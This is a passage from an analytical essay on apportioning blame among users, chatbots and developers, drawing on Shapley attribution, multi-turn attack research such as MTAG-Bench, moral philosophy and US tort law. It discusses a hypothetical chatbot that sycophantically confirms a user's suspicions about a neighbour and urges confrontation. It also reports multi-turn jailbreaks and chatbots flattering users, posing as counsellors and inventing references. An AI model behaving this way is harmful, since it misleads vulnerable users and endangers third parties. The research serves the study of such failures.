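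Researchers who use the Shapley value to explain other kinds of model have the same difficulty. Sundararajan and Najmi found that different ways of applying it give such different results that the proof of its uniqueness becomes "meaningless". *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which deals with models of physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with the result, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) discusses averaging over many baselines, which for a chatbot could mean many ordinary users. The result then depends less on any one choice, but each added baseline requires more computation, and someone still has to decide which users count as ordinary.

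A baseline can at least be chosen to fit the purpose. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss someone who was refused a loan. An explanation is more useful to this person if it covers only things they can change, such as getting a diploma, so the baseline should be someone of the same age. By the same reasoning, a fair comparison for the fifteen-year-old in the neighbour example is another fifteen-year-old who writes neutrally, not a calm adult. A comparison with an adult would count the effects of being fifteen as part of the user's contribution.

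Social standards can also supply a baseline. Halpern suggests ranking possible situations by how normal they are, judged by what usually happens and by moral or legal rules. When someone dies after a seat belt breaks in an extreme crash, people blame the crash if the belt met the legal standard, but the belt could count as a cause of the death if it fell short. If there were an agreed standard for how chatbots should handle growing suspicion, a model that just met it would be the obvious baseline. People would then argue about the standard, which is more useful than arguing about the formula.

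Some methods keep the baseline but give up dividing. Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure how blameworthy an action is by how much it raises the chance of a bad outcome compared with a stated alternative:

$$\delta(a,a') = \max\{0,\; P(\text{bad outcome} \mid a) - P(\text{bad outcome} \mid a')\}$$

Here $a$ is what the party did and $a'$ is the alternative. With the original figures, sending the man's messages instead of neutral ones scores 55 points, and supplying the lax model instead of the careful one scores 50. The two scores add up to far more than the 59 points available because each includes the whole combined effect. Schölkopf and Jin criticise Shapley-based blame because it can assign the most blame to whoever contributed most to a task, even though contributing more is not in itself a fault. Their scores avoid dividing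 the combined effect arbitrarily, but they do not give each party a percentage of the blame.

### Replaying real transcripts

All these calculations depend on what would have happened otherwise. Counterfactual replay estimates this by running a conversation again with one part changed. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) used it to build MTAG-Bench, a collection of 4,167 conversations, most of them artificial. Some are multi-turn attacks that ended in unsafe replies, and others are harmless, including many that resemble attacks.

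To find out which parts of an attack mattered, the researchers replaced passages in a user's message with neutral text, or the whole message with a stock request, such as one for a summary of the discussion so far. They then regenerated the model's replies, keeping the user's other messages the same, and measured how far a score for unsafe behaviour fell. A fall of at least 0.40 counted as strong evidence that the text mattered, and a fall of between 0.25 and 0.40 as weak evidence. If replacing a passage changed the score by less than 0.15, they used it as an example of text that did not matter. They discarded a trial if rerunning the original conversation did not reproduce it exactly.

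They then trained a smaller model, MTAG-Probe, to pick out the important words without replaying the conversation. In 182 unsafe test conversations, they deleted the 15% of the user's words that it ranked highest and regenerated the later replies. Of the conversations that still ended in an unsafe reply when rerun without deletions, 84.3% ended in a safe one with them. Deleting the same number of words at random made 49.5% safe, so much of the effect came from damaging the text, whichever words were removed. Deleting the most alarming words, according to a fixed list, made only 33.5% safe. The man's harmless-looking log might likewise matter more than any sentence in which he sounded angry.

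The important words also tended to come before the user's last message. When the researchers rescored edited transcripts without regenerating the replies, deleting words from the last message changed MTAG-Probe's own verdict from unsafe to safe in 2.2% of cases, while deleting words only from earlier messages changed it in 35.7%. An investigator who read only the man's thirtieth message would probably miss most of what led to the reply.

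The 84.3% does not measure the user's share of responsibility. In the invented figures, replacing the user's messages with neutral ones removes 55 of the 60 points of risk, or 92%, while keeping the messages but switching to the careful model removes 50, or 83%. Both percentages can be high because the user and the chatbot were both necessary to the result. MTAG-Bench tests the first change but not the second, since it credits evidence only to the user's messages. It can identify which of the user's words mattered, but not the user's share of the result. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out cases in which the chatbot's earlier replies contributed to the failure, as the suggested log did in the neighbour example.

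Another weakness is that the judges disagreed about which replies were unsafe. One automated judge labelled the rerun final reply unsafe in 99 of the 182 test conversations and another in only 51, although the success rate was 84.3% for both. Two human reviewers agreed that 117 of the conversations had ended in unsafe or partly unsafe behaviour. The attacked models were also much smaller than today's leading models. The experiment is good evidence that replay can locate influential text, but weak evidence of how often the same text would sway a current chatbot.

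Replay takes many runs. Having a language model judge from a single record which steps led to which takes less computation. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calculates Shapley-style shares this way for groups of cooperating AI agents, and proves that under certain conditions they equal the ordinary Shapley value. The shares can only be as good as the model's judgments about cause, which the paper checks against counterfactual tests. Subramanian and colleagues had less success when they asked language models to identify the user messages behind an unsafe outcome. In conversations with no such messages, the models still named some more than 94% of the time, compared with 28.7% for MTAG-Probe.

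### Through the chatbot's own messages

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a passage in a reply back through the conversation, including the assistant's own messages. The method scores how much the passage draws on each earlier message and follows the strongest links. When a link leads to something the assistant wrote, the method repeats the process from there. It stops at a user message or the standing instructions, or after eight steps.

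In one example from Tang and colleagues, an airline's assistant promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. A single-pass method traces the promise to a record that confirms the booking is cancelled but contains nothing about insurance. Tokengeist traces it through an earlier message, in which the assistant decided the customer was eligible, to the customer's health reason and the insurance entry in the booking. Tang and colleagues tested the method on 3,970 passages from 685 conversations. Single-pass methods found 11% to 38% of the original sources, and Tokengeist found 82% to 94%.

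In the neighbour example, a single-pass method might trace the advice to go next door back to the chatbot's statement that the neighbour was watching. Tokengeist could trace it further, through the "pattern" and the log, to the chatbot's suggestion that the user keep a log, and then to the user's first complaint about the lights. MTAG-Bench doesn't count any of the chatbot's steps in this chain as evidence.

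But a trace doesn't divide responsibility either. The method treats user messages and standing instructions as the original sources, so a complete trace ends there even when the chatbot made the decisive mistake. If the chatbot invented the "pattern", the trace would still lead back to the man's log. The middle of the chain is more useful for judging responsibility because it may show where the error came in. In tests on wrong or unsupported statements, Tokengeist was much better than single-pass methods at locating that point. However, the tests used conversations in which an assistant looks things up for customers, and language models produced the reference answers, so it is uncertain how well the method would trace a growing suspicion.

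### Nobody can rerun the user

Replays can regenerate the chatbot's side of a conversation, but not the user's. In MTAG-Bench, the later user messages stay the same, apart from any deletions, even when the new replies have changed the direction of the conversation. In a replay of the man's conversation, he would still paste in his log even if the chatbot had never suggested one.

The alternatives also have problems. A simulated user can respond to the new replies, but the result partly reflects the simulated user's behavior. Rerunning only the last reply avoids the need for a simulated user, but it treats the chatbot's earlier replies as given, so the calculation leaves out their part in encouraging the man. Estimates of influence from real logs use what people wrote, but cannot show what they would have written to a different chatbot.

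In the neighbour example, keeping the messages fixed probably makes the user's share too large. The 10% chance for the steering user and the careful model assumes that he sends the careful model the same thirty messages, including a log and growing certainty that the lax model encouraged. He might have calmed down if he had talked to the careful model from the start. If that lowered the chance to 3%, his share of the 59 points would fall from 32 (54%) to 28.5 (48%) and the model's would rise from 27 to 30.5, even though the conversation he actually had would be the same.

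## If the user is more to blame, is the developer less to blame?

Shapley shares add up to a fixed total, so every point added to the man's share comes off the model's. People often talk about blame the same way, saying that one party "shifts" it to another or that a reckless user "takes some of it off" the company. This implies that every bad result comes with a fixed amount of blame, so the more the user deserves, the less is left for the developer.

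### A fixed amount of blame

In "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman accepted that several people can be responsible for the same outcome, but denied that any of them is less responsible simply because the others are too.

Suppose two vandals push a parked car into a river together, and each is strong enough to have done it alone. It is more plausible that each is fully, though not solely, to blame than that they split a fixed amount of blame. The first vandal did the same thing, for the same reason, as he would have done without the second. If blame were a fixed amount, he would deserve only half as much because he had help, and only a tenth as much if he had nine helpers. Anyone planning a crime could then reduce his guilt by recruiting more people.

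In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* (2023), Blomberg argues that someone who intentionally creates the conditions for another person's free act, and so causes it, can be fully blameworthy for that act. The other person may be fully blameworthy too.

Compensation does involve a fixed amount to divide. If the neighbour's medical bills come to $10,000, the developer doesn't have to pay whatever part the man pays. People may assume without noticing that blame works the same way.

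### Blame in degrees

Blame can still come in degrees. Suppose the car is so heavy that it takes both vandals to move it. Some philosophers think each is less responsible for the loss because each only contributed to it. Zimmerman disagrees, arguing that every cause depends on other conditions. The push would also have failed if the bank had not sloped down to the water, and nobody thinks the slope makes the vandals less guilty. The usual reply is that people treat the slope as a normal background condition and the second push as a further cause.

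Even if that reply is right, blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among people. If a gust of wind had pushed equally hard in place of the second vandal, nobody could blame the wind, but the first vandal would have contributed exactly as much. His responsibility depends on his own contribution, whether or not anyone else is to blame for the rest.

Chockler and Halpern's formula ranks the cases the other way round, giving each vandal a lower score when either push would have been enough. Each score is lower because the other vandal also pushed, which is the reasoning Zimmerman objected to.

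In the neighbour example, the tester, the believer and the vulnerable user send identical messages, so the lax model contributes equally to the harmful reply in all three cases. The developer is no less to blame just because the user turns out to be the tester.

How large the user's contribution looks depends on what counts as normal use. If people often bring their worries to a chatbot and keep pressing them, then the model has to be able to handle messages like the man's, just as a car's brakes have to work in the rain. An elaborate jailbreak isn't normal use, so it counts as a larger contribution by the user.

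Each party's blame depends on how much it contributed to the harm, what it knew or should have known, how much control it had, and whether it was able to use that control.

| | Contribution to the reply | Knowledge | Control and capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Sent the messages | Knows he is steering | Full |
| Believer | Sent the same messages | Thinks he is reporting facts | Full, though fear may cloud his judgment |
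| Fifteen-year-old | Sent the same messages | May not know that chatbots flatter | Still developing |
| Adult in crisis | Sent the same messages | May mistake a suspicion for a fact | Reduced by illness |
| Developer | Trained the model | Has test results and records of use | Can change, restrict or withdraw the model |

The same fact can make the user more to blame and the developer less. If a user who means harm devises an ingenious new jailbreak, he is more to blame because he planned it, and the developer is less to blame because it was hard to foresee. But both may be highly blameworthy, as when a developer releases a model that it knows will encourage violence and a user exploits that to frighten somebody. If the user is sincere and the developer was careful, perhaps neither deserves much blame.

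### What excuses a user

The believer's best excuse is that he did not know what he was doing to the chatbot. In *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn give the example of someone who puts sugar in a cup of tea without knowing that it contains arsenic. They write that there is little disagreement that a blameless mistake of fact is an excuse. The believer makes such a mistake when he treats the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion, unaware that his own messages are producing it.

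The excuse fails if his ignorance was his own fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes how philosophers "trace" responsibility back to an earlier time, when a person may have met the conditions for blame even if he did not meet them when he acted. If the app had warned the man in the tenth exchange that it was probably just agreeing with him, and he had dismissed the warning without reading it, his later ignorance would be partly his own fault. A standard notice that chatbots can make mistakes seems too weak to have this effect, because it doesn't mention that he may be leading the chatbot.

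Blame also depends on how hard it was to do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* reports Björnsson's view that an ancient slaveholder is less blameworthy than a modern one because his society made it harder to show proper moral concern. By similar reasoning, a man whose chatbot has confirmed his suspicions for twenty exchanges is less blameworthy for keeping them than a man whose friends have tried to talk him out of them. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues support this, since even users who reasoned perfectly could become certain of something false.

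But this excuse covers only the man's effect on the chatbot. He doesn't need to understand language models to see that he should not threaten his neighbour, and ignorance of right and wrong is much less clearly an excuse than ignorance of fact. "The chatbot told me to" is therefore a poor defence for an adult who does something he could see was wrong. His sincere belief that the neighbour was watching him is a better defence, but it might excuse an angry conversation and still not excuse a punch.

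Youth and illness reduce blame only to the extent that they impair a person's ability to recognise reasons and act on them. A fifteen-year-old knows that hitting people is wrong, so he is partly to blame if he hits the neighbour, though less than an adult would be. An adult whose illness makes him certain that he is under surveillance may deserve no blame for insisting on it to a chatbot. But someone with mild depression who deliberately jailbreaks a chatbot to write threats is still to blame, because he knows what he is doing and could stop.

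The tester has no such excuse but may not need one, because looking for a model's faults can be worthwhile. His purpose and his use of the reply both matter. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) discusses a user who asks a model to "demonstrate" that an intervention works, requests references and then passes the text off as an objective summary of the evidence. It holds this user responsible for the deceptive request and for presenting unchecked text as authoritative. It also holds responsible an institution that lets such text into important work without checking it. Like Zimmerman, it denies that each party is less responsible because others are responsible too.

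### What makes a developer blameworthy

The developer is not excused just because it did not write the chatbot's thirtieth reply and could not have predicted its wording. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is to blame if a child fires it, even though he could not have known which child would pick it up, because he could have foreseen that kind of harm and easily prevented it.

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues apply a similar standard to AI companies by comparing chatbots with novels and video games. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who described fiction as a game of make-believe. A child can pretend a cup is a stethoscope, and a novel's text guides what readers imagine. Likewise, a chatbot's text lets users treat the chatbot as a friend or partner without believing it is one.

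Voinea and colleagues hold people morally responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and taken steps to prevent. A novelist chooses every word but has little control after publication. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of suicides among young men, but he could not change the copies already in readers' hands or control how people read them. Voinea and colleagues therefore expect novelists to take only basic care while writing, perhaps including a warning to readers.

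Game developers can do more because they can watch how people play and release updates. Riot Games, for example, analysed players' behaviour in *League of Legends* to detect abuse and intervene automatically. AI companies have less control than game developers over what each user sees, but they can monitor individual conversations and change the chatbot at any time. When the company behind the companion app Replika noticed its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it updated them to reduce erotic role-play.

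An AI company therefore has less control over the content than a novelist does, but more control after release. Voinea and colleagues base the company's greater responsibility on this control after release. Their argument is convincing for repeated failures, because after a hundred conversations like the man's, a company has had ample opportunity to learn of the problem and can act before the next one. For the earliest cases, the argument has to rest on what the company could have predicted from the chatbot's design, and Voinea and colleagues accept that some risks cannot be predicted.

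They also acknowledge that monitoring tools often misunderstand sarcasm and context. A company may have good reasons, such as privacy, to limit what it reads. But tracing applies to companies too, so a company cannot excuse itself merely by choosing not to look.

### The user as co-author

One objection is that chatbot users, unlike readers of novels, help to write the fiction. Voinea and colleagues describe Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She specified his personality and told him about her fantasies, and ChatGPT added details of its own, including two other lovers. Ayrin said she did not believe Leo was real. If a story like this ended badly, the company could say that the user had designed the character and could have changed it.

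Voinea and colleagues reply that companies design chatbots in ways that make fiction harder to tell from reality. A companion chatbot may tell a user that it missed her, remember what she said last month and flatter her, in an app that looks like the one she uses to text her friends. They call the result "leaky" fiction. They concede that most users can probably tell the two apart, but children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment styles may find it harder.

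This reply works well for the vulnerable user but not for the tester, who knows what he is talking to. The believer is harder to place because he is not pretending. His neighbour is real, and he thinks the surveillance is too. The comparison with fiction therefore fits him badly, but the argument from control and monitoring does not depend on it. A company can detect and reduce a chatbot's tendency to confirm suspicions whether or not its users are pretending.

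Voinea and colleagues also suggest that companies blur the line for commercial reasons, but they offer little direct evidence of any company's motives. Their conclusion does not depend on that evidence, since a company that can foresee the effect should try to prevent it whatever its reasons for the design. They ask companies to take reasonable steps, not to prevent every harm. But they think a company may have to restrict or withdraw its chatbot if grave harms keep recurring in foreseeable situations despite serious efforts.

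### When nobody seems to be to blame

If the believer has a good excuse and the developer took every reasonable step, perhaps nobody is to blame for the harmful reply. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines make such cases common.

Matthias explains that the manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual takes over control and therefore responsibility. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails when a machine learns while in use. In one of his examples, an elevator that adapts to traffic in the building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot pet learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and runs into a child. The manufacturers could not predict these actions, and the owners did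 not order them. Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust and that giving up such machines is unrealistic.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) extends the argument to chatbots that give advice. Engineers, designers, platform owners, regulators and users all affect the system, but none of them controls a particular reply. Each can therefore blame the system's complexity and play down their own part, which the paper calls "mutual deflection". According to *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), the model cannot be blamed instead, although people can judge its outputs by moral standards.

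Matthias's argument is weaker for chatbots than for his example of an elevator that keeps learning after it is installed. A chatbot's training normally stays fixed during a conversation while the transcript changes, so a developer can run thousands of test conversations before release and measure how often they go wrong. Matthias considers such statistics unhelpful because, he says, even if 97% of elevators run almost perfectly, that does not guarantee against errors.

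But blame does not usually require knowing which case will go wrong. If a developer knew that the lax model urged a confrontation in 60 of every 100 conversations like the man's, failing to predict this one would hardly be an excuse. Matthias admits in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point for chatbots, because if the developer did wrong, it did so when it trained, tested and released the model, long before the thirtieth reply.

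Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. By responsibility Kiener means answerability, which does not require fault. People must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind. Kiener's main example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous to tell them the accident had nothing to do with him. After a crash involving a self-driving lorry, the people who might have to answer include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. The difficulty is how to deal with so many people.

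Most philosophers do not recognise this as a form of moral responsibility, and Kiener does not claim that the argument for it is conclusive. Even if Kiener is right, Matthias's gap remains, because Kiener shows only that some people must explain themselves, not that they deserve blame. That may be enough, since accidents with no one to blame were common long before AI, and Matthias himself notes that societies use taxes and insurance to spread their costs.

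Other replies differ on how much can be fixed. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* (2024) distinguishes optimists, who think that technology, people or both together can fill the gaps, from pessimists, who doubt that anything can. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some gaps are welcome. Even if that is true for tragic choices, the man did not face one. He would have lost almost nothing by waiting until morning, and a good reply from the chatbot would have said so.

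### Whom do people blame?

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about 11 short scenarios. In each, participants compared a manipulative chatbot reply with a neutral one, and those who saw manipulation said who was responsible. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it invented academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. When it flattered the user, 6 blamed the user, and one of them said people "just blindly trust" it. Some participants blamed more than one party, and a few blamed nobody.

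These numbers are weak evidence about the man's case, because the scenarios were short and the users in them had not spent thirty exchanges steering the chatbot. The interviewers also offered the model, the company and the user as possible answers, which may have encouraged people to pick one. Those who picked the model may have meant only that it caused the problem. One said that it "might have bias", which could describe either a fault in a product or a wrong by an agent.

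The study is more informative about whether users have an excuse for missing sycophancy. Only 17 of the 34 participants recognised the flattery as manipulative, even with a neutral reply beside it. In another scenario, a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found this heart-warming and felt deceived only after reading the more responsible reply. The man in the neighbour example never sees a second reply. If people miss sycophancy this often, it is harder to call him careless for missing it.

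In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 people in four countries about a fictional person, Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin had produced the post with a standard language model, a model trained further on Robin's own writing, or no AI. The post either did a great deal of good or contained harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

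The table shows how using AI changed the average rating, compared with writing the post without it. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled the comparison there. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
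| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

In all three countries, Robin received less credit when using a standard model, but not significantly less blame. Earp and colleagues had predicted this kind of asymmetry, because good work earns less credit when it takes less effort or skill, but carelessness is enough for blame however the text was produced. Participants also gave more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one, though the researchers caution that the two scales may not be comparable.

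The result is some evidence against the view that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide. On that view, if people had assigned part of the blame to the model or its developer, they should have blamed Robin less when Robin used AI. But the participants rated only Robin, so the experiment cannot show how much they would have blamed the developer. Robin also published the post for others to read, and so is more like a tester who spreads a harmful reply than a believer who is deceived by one.

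Neither study can settle who deserves blame, because a majority can be wrong about that, especially if they do not know how much a user's messages shape the chatbot's replies. But such judgments show what people expect of users and companies. Jurors bring those expectations to court, where they may have to divide the fault into percentages that add up to 100.

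## How does the law divide fault between an injured person and a maker?

Jurors in most American states have been able to divide fault by percentage for only about fifty years. Before that, an injured person who was even slightly careless was supposed to lose the whole case. Both the old rule and its replacements belong to tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Judges and legislators developed these rules for road accidents, machines and hospitals. The tester, the believer and the vulnerable user would fare differently under them.

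### The old bar

Lawyers usually trace the old rule, contributory negligence, to *Butterfield v. Forrester*, an English case of 1809. A man rode hard into a pole that someone had left across the road, and he lost his case because he could have avoided it by riding with ordinary care. Under this rule, an injured person who was even 1% at fault lost the claim, however careless the other side had been (Votruba, 2020, *Dividing Responsibility*).

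Judges softened the rule by making an exception when the defendant had the "last clear chance" to prevent the harm. Open Casebook's *Contributory and Comparative Fault* reprints an old English judgment about a donkey on a highway. The man who ran into it had to pay even if the donkey should not have been there, because he could still have avoided it with proper care. In the neighbour example, each side could say that the other had the last clear chance, because the chatbot could have given a better thirtieth reply and the man could have stayed at home.

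The old bar is hardest on the believer. If a jury decides that he should have checked his suspicions with someone other than the chatbot, he gets nothing, no matter how bad the model was. The tester would lose too. The fifteen-year-old has a better chance, because courts generally compare a child's care with that of a sensible child of the same age. Votruba found in 2019 that Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. still kept the bar in some form, and Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* also describes it as the law in a handful of states and D.C.

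### Dividing the damages

In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court of California adopted comparative fault, which reduces an injured person's damages by their percentage of the blame. This replaced a rule that barred injured people from recovering anything if their own negligence contributed to the injury. Nga Li had turned left across three lanes of traffic in Los Angeles in 1968, and a speeding taxi hit her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent and therefore awarded her nothing. The Supreme Court noted that jurors had often ignored the old rule and reduced the award instead.

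California chose the "pure" form, in which the injured person recovers something even when mostly at fault. Most states have a "modified" form with a cut-off. By Votruba's count, ten states barred the claim when the injured person's share of fault reached 50%, and 23 barred it only when that share exceeded 50%. Twelve had the pure form, but Florida has since dropped it for most negligence cases, and the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 431* (2025) bars claims at 51% from January 2026.

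Suppose the man goes next door, the neighbour shoves him off the step, and his damages total $1,000,000. A jury puts 60% of the fault on him and 40% on the developer. He receives $400,000 under the pure rule and nothing under either modified rule or the old bar. The table shows the award for other percentages.

| User's share of fault | Pure rule | Barred at 50% | Barred above 50% | Contributory negligence |
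|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| 49% | $510,000 | $510,000 | $510,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 51% | $490,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Cut-offs matter a great deal when the percentage of fault is uncertain. In the invented figures for the neighbour example, the man's Shapley share was 54% when the comparison was with a careful model and 47% when it was with a strict one. If jurors adopted those numbers, he would receive $460,000 with the first comparison and $530,000 with the second under the pure rule. Under a rule that bars recovery when his share is above 50%, he would receive nothing with the first and $530,000 with the second.

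All three users could recover some damages under the pure rule. This assumes, for comparison, that the tester really has a suspicious neighbour and follows the advice to see what happens. Under a modified rule, the tester's share of fault would probably be above the limit, so he would recover nothing, while the fifteen-year-old's would probably be below it. The believer's share might be close to the limit, where a few percentage points determine whether he gets about half his damages or none.

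### What the percentages measure

Jurors are not supposed to calculate a causal share. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has a volume on apportionment, which the institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, drafted after nearly every state had adopted comparative liability. Section 8 sets out two groups of factors for assigning percentages:

- the nature of each person's risky conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it, or intent to cause the harm
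- the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm

The commentary adds each person's abilities and disabilities to the circumstances jurors may consider. It also uses "shares of responsibility" rather than "shares of causation", because the second phrase wrongly suggests that jurors can divide a single injury by who caused which part.

The three users sent the same messages, so jurors could assign them different percentages of fault only if their awareness or abilities differed. The tester's percentage should therefore be the highest. The developer's awareness also counts, so test results showing that the model often confirms suspicions would increase the developer's share.

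It is unclear how jurors should combine the two groups of factors into one number. Edelman writes in *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?* that although apportionment has become commonplace, the theory behind it is little understood. A case before the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2002) shows how much shares of blame can differ from shares of cause. A man had suffered a head injury while not wearing an available helmet. The jurors divided the blame for the accident 70–30 between him and the people he sued, and the blame for the missing helmet 60–40. They then found that the missing helmet had caused 90% of his injuries.

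Different people also give very different percentages for the same facts. Votruba asked 210 adults online about Rick, who speeds along a wet, foggy road and hits a bus that has run out of fuel and is partly blocking the lane. Among the 165 people in the main analysis, who all considered Rick negligent, the average share assigned to his driving was 63%, but answers ranged from 0% to 100%. About a quarter gave him less than half. Only 35 chose a number that wasn't a multiple of ten, and 15.8% chose exactly 50%. A juror who picks 50% to mean "they were both to blame" may therefore leave the injured person with nothing in a state that bars claims at 50%.

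People gave Rick a larger share of the fault if they tended to explain behaviour by personality, and a smaller share if they tended to explain it by circumstances. Together these tendencies accounted for only 6% of the variation. The participants answered alone, and real jurors might move closer together as they deliberate. Still, jurors in the believer's case could disagree in a similar way, depending on whether they see a suspicious man or an ordinary man whom a chatbot kept encouraging.

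### When the maker took every care

Comparative fault began as a rule about negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if the maker was not negligent. A jury therefore has no obvious way to compare a person's carelessness with a product's defect.

The Supreme Court of California dealt with this problem in *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978). Kirk Daly's car hit a metal fence on a freeway, the driver's door flew open, and he was thrown out and killed. He would probably have had only minor injuries if he had stayed inside. His family blamed an exposed button on the door latch. The defendants replied that he had been drunk and had used neither the seat belt nor the door lock, and the jury found for them.

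The judges ordered a reversal, because under the law at the time of the trial the jurors might wrongly have treated Daly's conduct as a complete defence. For future cases, they extended comparative fault to strict liability. They answered three main objections:

- Some lawyers said that fault and defect were apples and oranges. The judges accepted that "equitable apportionment or allocation of loss" would be a more accurate name, but thought fairness mattered more than tidy terms.
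- Others feared that makers would have less reason to build safe products. The judges replied that a maker still pays most of the loss when the user was only a little careless, and cannot count on the next victim having been careless at all.
- To the objection that jurors could not make the comparison, they answered that juries in shipping cases had been doing so for decades. Those jurors first decide whether the ship's condition helped cause the injury, then whether the sailor's negligence did, and then give the sailor's percentage.

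Justice Stanley Mosk dissented in *Daly v. General Motors Corp.*, accusing the majority of bringing negligence into product liability under another name.

The reply about incentives is weaker for chatbots than for door latches. Many people whose car doors fly open have done nothing wrong, but a user who gets a harmful response after thirty exchanges has nearly always helped to produce it. If jurors treated all steering as fault, the developer could expect to pay reduced damages in almost every case. Jurors should not do this, because a user can help to produce a harmful response without being careless.

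Under *Daly*, the tester would recover less, and so might a believer who ignored a clear warning, but a complete bar would leave both with nothing. The court also held that jurors must judge the design of the whole product, including its safety features, so a developer could cite its monitors and warnings to argue that the chatbot was not defective. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is disputed in current American cases.

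### Misuse

A maker is not liable for an injury that results from an unforeseeable use of its product. But it has to allow for foreseeable misuse, which is use against the product's instructions that the maker should have expected. People stand on chairs, for example, and open paint tins with screwdrivers. Such misuse does not free the maker from liability, because a reasonable design or a better warning might have reduced the danger. The user's carelessness may still lower the compensation.

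States have disagreed about how much difference misuse makes. The California judges in *Daly* mention a 1974 case in which an Oklahoma court treated drunk driving as product misuse that barred any recovery, and a 1977 case in which a Texas court treated misuse as grounds for reducing recovery by a percentage.

This defence is unlikely to work against the believer, because bringing a worry to a chatbot is an ordinary use. The same is true of the vulnerable user, at least if the company knows that teenagers and people in crisis use its chatbot. A fifteen-year-old user would still be foreseeable even if the terms of service barred people under eighteen.

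The defence fits the tester best, but imperfectly, because makers can foresee jailbreaks in general, though perhaps not a particular new method. Courts would have to decide how specific the maker's foresight must be. A tester who used a well-known method would have a better argument against this defence than one who invented his own.

### Assumption of risk

A person assumes a risk by knowingly and voluntarily accepting it. In *Li*, the Supreme Court of California distinguished two situations. In the first, the injured person agrees in advance that the defendant need not take the usual care, which reduces the defendant's duty. In the second, the person unreasonably takes on a specific known danger that the defendant's negligence created. The court treated the second situation as a form of contributory negligence and counted it when assigning percentages of fault.

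A maker used to have a complete defence if the user knew of a product's defect and chose to use it anyway, until *Daly* abolished that defence as a separate bar. The judges pointed out that the old rule rewarded a maker for making its product so obviously defective that the user must have noticed. Under that rule, a developer would have had a better defence if its chatbot's flattery were obvious than if it were subtle.

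The tester comes close to assuming the risk, since he knows that a chatbot may give dangerous advice under pressure and deliberately applies that pressure. If he then follows the advice, his percentage of fault should be high. The believer does not know the specific danger, that his own messages are producing the chatbot's agreement, and he cannot learn it from the standard notice that chatbots make mistakes. The fifteen-year-old may not understand even that notice, and someone in a severe crisis may be unable to make the voluntary choice that assumption of risk requires.

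### Superseding cause

A superseding cause is a later act so independent or unexpected that the law stops holding the earlier wrongdoer liable. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the institute's earlier summary, a later act does not cut off liability if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Urging a frightened man to confront somebody is dangerous mainly because he might do it, so the developer would have a weak argument that his decision to go next door was a superseding cause. Setting fire to the house might be a good candidate if nothing in the conversation had suggested he would do that.

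This reasoning helps the believer and the vulnerable user. It helps the tester less, because a developer has little reason to expect people to act on advice that they tricked the chatbot into giving and do not believe.

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because it was the person's own deliberate act. Under a long-standing exception in the Restatement (Second), a defendant whose negligence causes another person's delirium or insanity can be liable if that condition leaves the person unable to understand the act or resist the impulse. Another exception applies to hospitals, jails and others with a duty to prevent self-harm. Later Illinois decisions cite the Illinois Appellate Court's *Winger v. Franciscan Med. Ctr* (1998) in allowing families to recover even when the dead person's own act was the intervening cause.

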